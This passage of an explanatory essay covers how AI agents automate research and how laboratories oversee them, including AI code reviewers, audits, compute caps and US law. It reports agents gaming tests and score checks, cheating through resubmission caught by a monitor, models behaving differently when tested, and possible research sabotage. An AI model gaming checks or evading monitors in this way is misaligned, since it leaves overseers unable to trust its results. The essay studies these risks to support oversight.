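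The comparison also works well when someone can say exactly what the result should be. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a routine without changing its output. She can run the old and new versions on a million inputs and compare their outputs. She still has to check that the inputs cover the unusual cases, but she can learn most of what she needs to know without reading the new code.

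It works much less well for an ordinary instruction. A programming language defines what each program means, so a compiler doesn't decide what the program should do. An agent has to fill in whatever its instructions leave out. Suppose the researcher who was testing the effect of duplicates in training data tells an agent to remove them, but doesn't say what counts as a duplicate. To save time, the agent compares only the first 200 characters of each file. Many unrelated programs begin with the same copyright notice, so the filter deletes thousands of files that were not duplicates.

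The experiment runs without errors, and the model trained on the filtered data does worse. She concludes that removing duplicates is harmful. She understood the research question and chose a good test, but the mistake was in how the filter was implemented, a decision she didn't know anyone had made. She might have caught it by reading the filter, or by looking at a sample of the deleted files if she had thought to ask for one.

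With a compiler, the programmer also keeps a complete description of what she asked for, because anyone can still read the source code. Her instructions to an agent are usually much vaguer than the program it writes. To know exactly what that program does, she has to read the code, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

Trust in compilers also rests on evidence that doesn't apply to agents. Millions of programmers use the same few compilers, so someone usually finds a serious bug, and specialists can then fix it for everyone. An agent may write a different program each time it gets the same instruction, and a laboratory may use each program for only one experiment. A specialist who checks one of these programs learns something about how the agent tends to work, but she can't vouch for the next program the way a compiler engineer can vouch for the next translation.

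Unlike compilers, agents sometimes try to pass a test by changing it. A researcher who reads only an agent's summaries depends on the agent to tell her when it has done this.

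## Automating oversight and safety research

The four premises all measure work in human hours, which made sense when people did all the checking and safety research. AI systems now do some of both. If an AI reviewer reads every code change, a laboratory can spend fewer staff hours on review and still catch more flaws. If agents run safety experiments, a team can finish more of them in a week.

The hours people spend on oversight are still worth measuring, because oversight requires understanding as well as control, and machine checks can't replace human understanding. An AI reviewer that blocks a bad change adds a little control, but if nobody looks at what it blocks, people understand the process no better than before.

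Laboratories will have to rely on such tools to some extent, because agents write far more than people can read. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, while 1,000 full-time readers would get through about 100 million words. The agents would have to write nonstop to reach that total, and most of it would be routine, but even a hundredth of it would be far too much for them to read.

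### An AI reviewer for code

Before a change enters Anthropic's codebase, an automated reviewer built on Claude checks it for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so catching even a third of them is a gain.

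The analysis covers only bugs that caused an incident. A flaw that makes an experimental result slightly wrong, or gives an agent access it shouldn't have, may never cause an incident, so the reviewer could be much better or worse at finding such flaws. Code for a website also differs from code for training a model. Because Anthropic says its engineers wrote the old code, the analysis doesn't show how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the code.

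The figure also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 12 changes in 10,000 contain a bug that will cause an incident, and the reviewer catches 4 of them. If it also flags 2% of the sound changes, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, engineers spend about 8 hours on false alarms for each bug caught. If it flags 20%, they spend about 83 hours per bug and will probably start to ignore the warnings.

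Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of error. They collected 90 changes that agents had written to fix problems in Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

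At the highest effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, down from 67% at the lowest. No other combination of model and effort did better. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes. An Opus review cost less than ten cents on average.

The 45% figure may make AI reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the stricter test may check for something the original bug report didn't require, so a reviewer could have been right to accept them. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, whose software relies on this kind of AI reviewer, but that interest would be unlikely to make them exaggerate its weaknesses.

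Even a reviewer this weak could help people catch more flaws in the same amount of time. The team of ten in the earlier example produced 400 changes a week, 20 of them flawed, and had 25 hours for review. In that time, people could read 50 changes carefully and catch 1.5 flaws on average. If an AI reviewer reads all 400, catches 55% of the flaws and wrongly flags 9% of the sound changes, it flags about 45. People can examine those in 23 hours, and if they recognise every real flaw the AI flags, they catch 11.

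On these numbers, an hour of human review catches about eight times as many flaws with the tool as without it, which supports premise 3. But 9 flawed changes still get through each week, up from 2 before the team had agents, and nobody on the team has read any of the 9.

### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

A second AI reviewer might find some of those 9 flaws, but how many depends on whether it tends to miss the same ones as the first. If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of flaws, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

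*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of flaws will together miss 16% if their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and 28% if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, so together they still miss 40%.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to code that one AI writes and another reviews. Two models from the same family have learned from largely the same data and rewards, so they probably share gaps in knowledge. An agent leaves many flaws in its code because it doesn't recognise them, and a reviewer running on the same model may miss them too.

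But a model can often find flaws in its own work when they come from carelessness rather than ignorance. In *Broken by Default* (2026), language models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be insecure. When told to look for security problems, they recognised 70 as insecure. That instruction was a large hint, and since all the code was insecure, the result doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

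Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The two models still missed the same errors more often than they would have if their misses were unrelated. For code alone, a single review by the original model scored slightly better than one by a different model.

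A reviewing model's skill may matter more than whether it differs from the model that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed drafts and broke 5 that had worked. GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's failed drafts and broke 13 working ones, although it did much better on its own drafts, fixing 21 and breaking 6. A laboratory that brings in a weaker model for variety could therefore end up with worse code.

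Public records of code review can't show how much shared blind spots matter in practice, because they usually name the product that reviewed a change and not the model behind it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) suggests a controlled test in which researchers plant known defects in realistic changes, then compare how many defects the model that wrote the change, a related model and an unrelated model each find. A laboratory could run this test on its own code.

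People probably have different blind spots from AI models, which is a reason to keep some human reviewers even if an AI catches more flaws. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that human review may become less effective. Training on human approval teaches a model to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so a method that works on today's agents may fail on later ones.

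### The checking that people still do

People who use an AI reviewer can spend less time reading code, but they have to spend more time explaining what it is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that a reviewer that has only the code can't compare it with what its author wanted. The duplicate filter in the earlier example, which compared only the first 200 characters of each file, could pass such a review because it worked as written. If the researcher had specified that unrelated programs must stay in the data, an AI reviewer could have tested the filter against that rule. But writing good specifications takes time, and she would have had to foresee the problem.

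People also have to decide how far to trust the AI reviewer's approval. That approval may be enough for a change to a chart but not for one that gives agents more access to the cluster. To find out what the reviewer misses, people can occasionally plant flaws in the code and read a sample of the changes it has approved. This takes far fewer hours than reading every change, but only people who know the system well can do it.

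Once AI does much of the checking, the hours people spend on review are a poor measure of how many flaws a laboratory catches. Those hours still matter, because without any human review the laboratory would have no independent way of knowing whether its AI reviewer worked.

### Agents that do safety research

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents carry out a research project in alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The agents studied how a weak model can teach a stronger one, a small version of the problem of how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

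The weak model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and often gets it wrong. The strong model has only these predictions to learn from. Researchers look for a training method that makes it do as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. They score each method by

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score).

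Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from the correct answers. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to about 65%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to just over 79%.

In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

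The comparison favors the agents. They could invent new methods, and together they worked about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days. They could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. When the team closed these loopholes, the agents found others.

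The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

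People still chose the problem and built the test. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, which made the search much faster. The $18,000 covers only computing power and model use, not the researchers' time. Wen and colleagues say that checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. They conclude that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research.

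### Ten known failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model, and each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

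The agents had to improve the model on three to five safety tests at once. A method received an overall score of zero if the model's score on any one test did not improve. An automatic check also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly reduced misbehaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns of conversation. But when agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't generalise, so the results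 depended on having a good set of tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers covered. But each human proposal was a single attempt, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that once a good test exists, extra human hours may add little to the search for a method.

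In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the 65% was measured with Petri, the same test the agent was directly trying to improve on, so the model might do less well on a test the agent hadn't aimed at. Anthropic also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

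A monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal cheating in its written reasoning.

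Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" matters because someone had already identified each of the ten failures and built tests for it. If someone spends a week building a test and agents then try 150 methods on it, a time sheet would record only 40 hours of safety research, which greatly understates the work done. All 150 attempts may be worthless if the test is poor.

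### Whether safety research will keep pace

If agents speed up safety research as much as capability research, a laboratory can keep the two in balance without changing how its researchers divide their time. OpenAI gives a reason for hope: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." The same agents can write training code or build safety tests, and a laboratory can assign more of them to safety if it has the computing power. But OpenAI also says it can't assume safety will keep pace.

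In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment, for example with automated audits like Petri. In his view, they only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superhuman AI themselves. Because this AI would work at a human level in their own field, they could still understand its work.

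Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without a clear measure of success, and that research taste may be difficult to automate. But decisions that depend on taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating the engineering would still help a great deal. By the same arithmetic as in the example week, if such decisions took 10% of the time and agents did everything else instantly, the team could work ten times as fast.

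In an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager willing to give up 25% must expect the tools to help each remaining person get at least a third more done. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026, but the staff had a newer model and answered a different question. The poll also didn't cover capability teams, so it can't show whether safety research gained less.

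Lermen argues that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to score. The best models solved around 20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it came out in 2024, and more than 85% by early 2026. An agent can keep working to raise such a score, and a model can't easily fake a high one. Honesty and a willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and measure. Chen and colleagues found tests for deception and power seeking, but they accept that these only approximate how a model will behave in real use.

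A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is in a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that internal signals in Claude Mythos Preview suggested this recognition in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Leike thinks this problem has had a fairly small effect so far. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of them and behaved better.

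Lermen also points out that alignment researchers have to answer conceptual questions that no benchmark can settle, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Using AI to oversee research is also circular, because a laboratory needs an overseer it can trust, and building one is one of the goals of alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even sound studies can add up to a misleading conclusion about safety. If the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals start at even, and ten independent studies each halve them, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and provide no evidence if it is wrong, the chance is about 5%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

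The optimists accept part of this. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people evaluate fairly well, but accepts that such alignment work is harder to judge than work meant only to raise a number. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow.

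Capability research also includes work that is hard to score, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of each field agents can do. If agents do a share *p* of the work *g* times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole field speeds up by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*g*).

Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people and can do 80% of capability research but only 40% of safety research. Capability research then becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. A laboratory that used to devote 20% of its researchers' time to safety would have to devote 36% to keep the old ratio of safety results to capability results. The 80% and 40% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real shares.

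### Evidence that would separate the two sides

More experiments on problems with a clear score would do little to settle the disagreement, because agents already do very well on such problems in both capability and safety research. For example, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In safety research, the result of the experiment with weak and strong models was similarly striking.

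A better test would use questions that have no simple score but whose answers researchers already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that finished too recently for the agents to have learned about them in training, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with two unpublished papers. Researchers could choose 20 safety projects and 20 capability projects of similar difficulty and give agents the same budget for each. Human teams would need to attempt the same projects for comparison, and experts could grade all the results without knowing who produced them. If agents fell much further behind people on the safety projects, that would support Lermen. If they did about equally well in both fields, that would support Leike and OpenAI.

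Bowkis and colleagues also propose a test in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. Before people relied on automated safety research, the results would show them which errors they could expect to catch. If the second team found most of the errors, that would weaken the argument that safety research is too hard to check.

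The most direct evidence of whether the current tests measure safety would come from models in use. If agents' fixes also prevented failures that nobody had a test for at the time, the tests would be measuring real improvements in safety. But if new models kept misbehaving in ways the tests had missed, agents could keep raising test scores without making the models much safer. For the most dangerous failures, this evidence could come too late, because a laboratory would learn that its tests were inadequate only after deploying the model.

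## Measuring the division of time and setting it by rule

A laboratory could produce the missing table of researchers' hours fairly easily. Chan and colleagues propose software that monitors researchers' screens and uses an AI model to classify what they are doing. METR's team did something similar by hand in its first trial.

Eight of the scheme's eleven categories cover ordinary research work, such as writing code, designing experiments, analysing results, reading papers and attending meetings. The other three are directing AI coding assistants, reviewing what AI has produced and debugging its behaviour. A company would report the mean and median share of time its researchers spend on each category, and repeat the measurement over time.

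A laboratory that measures how its researchers divide their time needs both the mean and the median. If two of ten researchers spend half their week on review and the other eight do none, the mean is 10% and the median is zero. The mean shows how much review the laboratory gets, and the gap between the two shows that the review depends on very few people.

The categories don't capture oversight very well, because reviewing code for speed looks much the same on a screen as reviewing it for safety. A company could measure oversight time more accurately by asking reviewers to note what they were checking for and what kind of project it was.

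Software also can't record everything that matters. Chan and colleagues mention time spent thinking outside the office, as well as mental effort, since an hour of reviewing AI output may be more demanding than the hour of work it replaced. Hours can also shift because the company has changed its priorities, even if automation hasn't changed. Staff may object to having their screens watched, and anyone who knows the company counts review time can leave a code change open while doing something else. Keeping only weekly totals for each category and deleting the rest would reduce privacy concerns. Even with these problems, Chan and colleagues consider tracking time with software among the most feasible ways for a company to start tracking oversight.

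### Two laboratories with the same review hours

Time records need other figures beside them. Imagine two laboratories with 100 researchers each, who spend a quarter of their 40-hour weeks reviewing agents' code. Both laboratories therefore get 1,000 hours of review a week. Agents at each produce 2,000 changes a week, and people review a randomly chosen half. Some months later, specialists examine a sample of the changes that entered the codebase and find these defect rates:

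| Changes | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 1% | 6% |
| Not reviewed | 3% | 6% |
| All | 2% | 6% |

Laboratory B has three times as many defects as laboratory A, and its review seems to achieve nothing, because reviewed and unreviewed changes both have a defect rate of 6%. The overall rate would also be 6% if 3% of its reviewed changes and 9% of its unreviewed ones had defects. Review would then remove two thirds of the defects in the changes it covered, as it does at laboratory A, and the agents would be the problem. Time records look the same in either case, so Chan and colleagues want companies to break down defects by the kind of review each output received.

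Real defect records are harder to interpret. People tend to review the riskiest changes most carefully, which can make reviewed code look worse than it is. A laboratory that searches harder finds more defects, and two companies may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a research result. Chan and colleagues consider these records the most laborious of their oversight measures. They suggest checking random samples of code changes, data analyses and logs of how someone monitored a training run.

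Staff surveys could help explain laboratory B's problem if they compare teams. If its pre-training team reports that AI has tripled its output while its safety team reports a 20% gain, the same review hours in pre-training must now cover three times as much work. People may overestimate their gains, but the comparison is still useful if both teams do so to a similar degree.

Headcount matters because the time records give shares of the week. Suppose laboratory B had 150 researchers a year ago, who together spent 1,000 hours a week on review, or 17% of their time. If the company then cut 50 people and total review hours stayed the same, review would take up 25% of the remaining researchers' time.

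Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and some might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data under a standard method.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these measures includes a threshold at which a laboratory should stop. Their comprehension audits would set one by requiring the laboratory to halt work that the people responsible can't explain.

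Outside auditors choose a "contribution", a piece of work with its own purpose, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may contain hundreds of code changes. The auditors study it and then, at short notice, interview the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

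The team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process it followed, and be familiar with the findings and the analysis. It doesn't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands. Only one person needs to know the answer on each important point. An auditor who asked what counted as a duplicate would probably have exposed the faulty filter in the earlier example.

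A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the laboratory must hold back every system that depends on the work, including systems it uses only internally, until the team shows it has fixed the gap. If a team keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases.

The audit tests understanding, not research quality. Errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures, so a supervisor who could explain every detail of the rejected NeurIPS papers might well pass.

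Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and they pick *n* at random,

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance drops to 83% if a tenth would fail and 58% if a twentieth would. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a 99% chance in the last case would take 90 audits. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, the 99% chance with 17 audits would fall to about 90%.

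Random audits can find a failure and still miss most of the others. Suppose a laboratory finishes 400 contributions in a quarter and 100 of them would fail. Seventeen random audits would catch about four of those, and the other 96 would go ahead. So the audits would have to work mainly by prompting closer scrutiny after a failure and giving everyone a reason to prepare. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

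The audits themselves would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving auditors access and training. Preparing for audits could take far more time. If each of 1,000 researchers spent 3 hours a week working through agents' code, as in the earlier example, preparation would take 3,000 hours a week. The purpose of the rule is to move those hours from producing work to understanding it.

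Staff could try to cram before an interview, so the notice is short and auditors ask what people understood when they approved the work. A laboratory could also keep one expert on each project who understands it while everybody else stops reading the code. This would satisfy the standard as long as the expert had a real part in the work. It would be better than having nobody who understands the project, but the team would lose that knowledge if the expert left. Bodkin and colleagues would then give the team about two months to regain its understanding of an important system.

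Managers may also blame individuals for failing to understand more code than anyone could read. The proposal bars punishment and makes the team responsible, but it would be hard to stop a manager from remembering whose failure blocked a release. Auditors who depend on the laboratory for income may hesitate to fail it.

No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, and the grading standards are untested. If auditors found no problems in a pilot, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

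### Reserving hours or computing power

The most direct rule would reserve a share of researchers' hours for oversight. If a laboratory of 100 people working 40-hour weeks had to raise that share from 10% to 20%, it would move 400 hours a week to oversight. But it could meet the target by relabelling the bug reviews it already does for commercial reasons. Nobody knows the right percentage either, because it depends on how much new oversight each hour of capability work requires. No laboratory or government seems to have adopted such a rule. Chan and colleagues leave for future research the question of whether to require human oversight.

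Computing power is easier to count than hours. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of computing power for alignment failed partly because nobody had settled what it meant, so a binding share would need a much clearer definition. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a rule. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for developing capabilities. The group calls its proposals tentative, and would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule seemed to work.

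A cap this tight would change how people spend their week. In the earlier example, AI let a researcher prepare in 12 hours all the experiments her share of the cluster could run. If the cap left her a tenth of that share, she could prepare enough experiments to use it in little more than an hour. She might spend some of the remaining time designing better experiments, but safety research would have five times as much computing power available, and many of her colleagues would probably move to it. Demand for oversight would also grow more slowly, because agents would run fewer capability experiments.

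The obvious way around the cap is to label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on the safety share. A company that hid capability work there would fund the work alone, but its competitors would benefit too. However, companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models they build.

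A company could also have a customer generate training data with its models, then buy that data from the customer. To prevent this, the proposal bans companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

The cap would slow progress considerably, and foreign competitors might not adopt one. The group estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. It also concedes that most of the extra time from a fixed cap would come while models were still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable. No government has adopted the cap.

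### Keeping the newest models out of research

As an alternative to the cap, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Automation would then free less of researchers' time. If older agents made the researcher in the example week twice as fast at coding instead of four times as fast, her coding would take 8 hours instead of 4, and the time freed would fall from 12 hours to 8.

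She might get more out of each hour of oversight, though, because people would have had nine months to learn how the model tends to fail. The public would probably also have been using it by then. The group itself argues that the delay postpones when a model capable of sabotaging research gets the chance to do so. The delay would slow progress most if AI were improving itself quickly, so people who doubt that AI will do this have less reason to oppose the delay.

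Enforcing the delay would require auditors to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. For example, an engineer could ask the newest model a general programming question and put the answer into training code. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would make the rule easier to evade, but without them safety researchers would have to work with older models too. This rule is also still a proposal.

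### Safety cases and evaluators inside the company

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule would let companies continue only while outside assessors judge the risk to be below a limit. The assessors would examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group suggests, as an example, a limit of about 1% a month for the chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group calls this enormously high, but it uses an illustrative figure of 75% for the risk if development goes ahead at full speed.

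Under this rule, researchers would have a reason to spend time on monitoring, emergency plans and tests of whether their safeguards work, because better evidence would let the company move faster. Requiring a fixed share of hours gives no such reward for doing oversight well. But companies would press assessors to accept weak arguments, and even studies done in good faith can mislead if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. The rule might also favour work that lowers this month's risk over alignment research that takes years.

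A rule based on safety cases would also need many skilled assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on these grounds. Under that framework, a government body would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if that body missed its deadline. The safety-case rule would be just as weak if training could resume whenever the assessors fell behind.

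No government requires safety cases of this kind. OpenAI has tightened its own requirements for evidence during training, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

The proposal closest to adoption is embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to using them in September 2026, and Anthropic also wants governments to require them. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work.

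Evaluators add some hours of oversight but also take up some of employees' time, because employees have to explain the company's systems to them. They could have a larger effect by checking figures that outsiders now have to take on trust, including time records and the use of computing power. A company could still steer evaluators towards its best-run projects or restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Evaluators are also under pressure to avoid losing access to any leading laboratory, because there are so few. A regulator that assigned evaluators to companies would reduce that pressure.

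### What the law requires

As of late November 2026, no US law appears to require a laboratory to report how much of its research AI does, how its researchers divide their time or how many people oversee its agents. Laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

One provision of California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could presumably comply by describing its monitoring without giving staff numbers. Toner and colleagues judged in January that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did much to reveal how far companies had automated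 research.

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight, but it concerns the people who oversee high-risk systems in use. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A table of researchers' hours would fit naturally in these summaries, but they need not include one.

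Tam's *United States*, an overview of the new rules, reports that Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028. Because these are compliance audits, they would probably cover oversight staffing only where a company had made a commitment about it. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Federal policy still relies mainly on voluntary measures, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require audits or incident reports.

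Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). This proposal comes closest to providing the missing figures. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it would also override some state laws, including some on outside evaluation. On 18 November, California recommended new legislation with ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

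Compulsory disclosure could have drawbacks. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, some participants who had worked in government said that companies already shared information informally, and that strict requirements might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share. A law could also specify metrics that soon become outdated. As a compromise, companies could give detailed figures to the government and a general account to the public.

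Chan and colleagues likewise favour confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals hide little when so few companies report. If there were only two, for example, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. They suggest that the reports start with computing power, spending, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the use of AI in major decisions. They leave researchers' time off that list, even though they want companies to track it.
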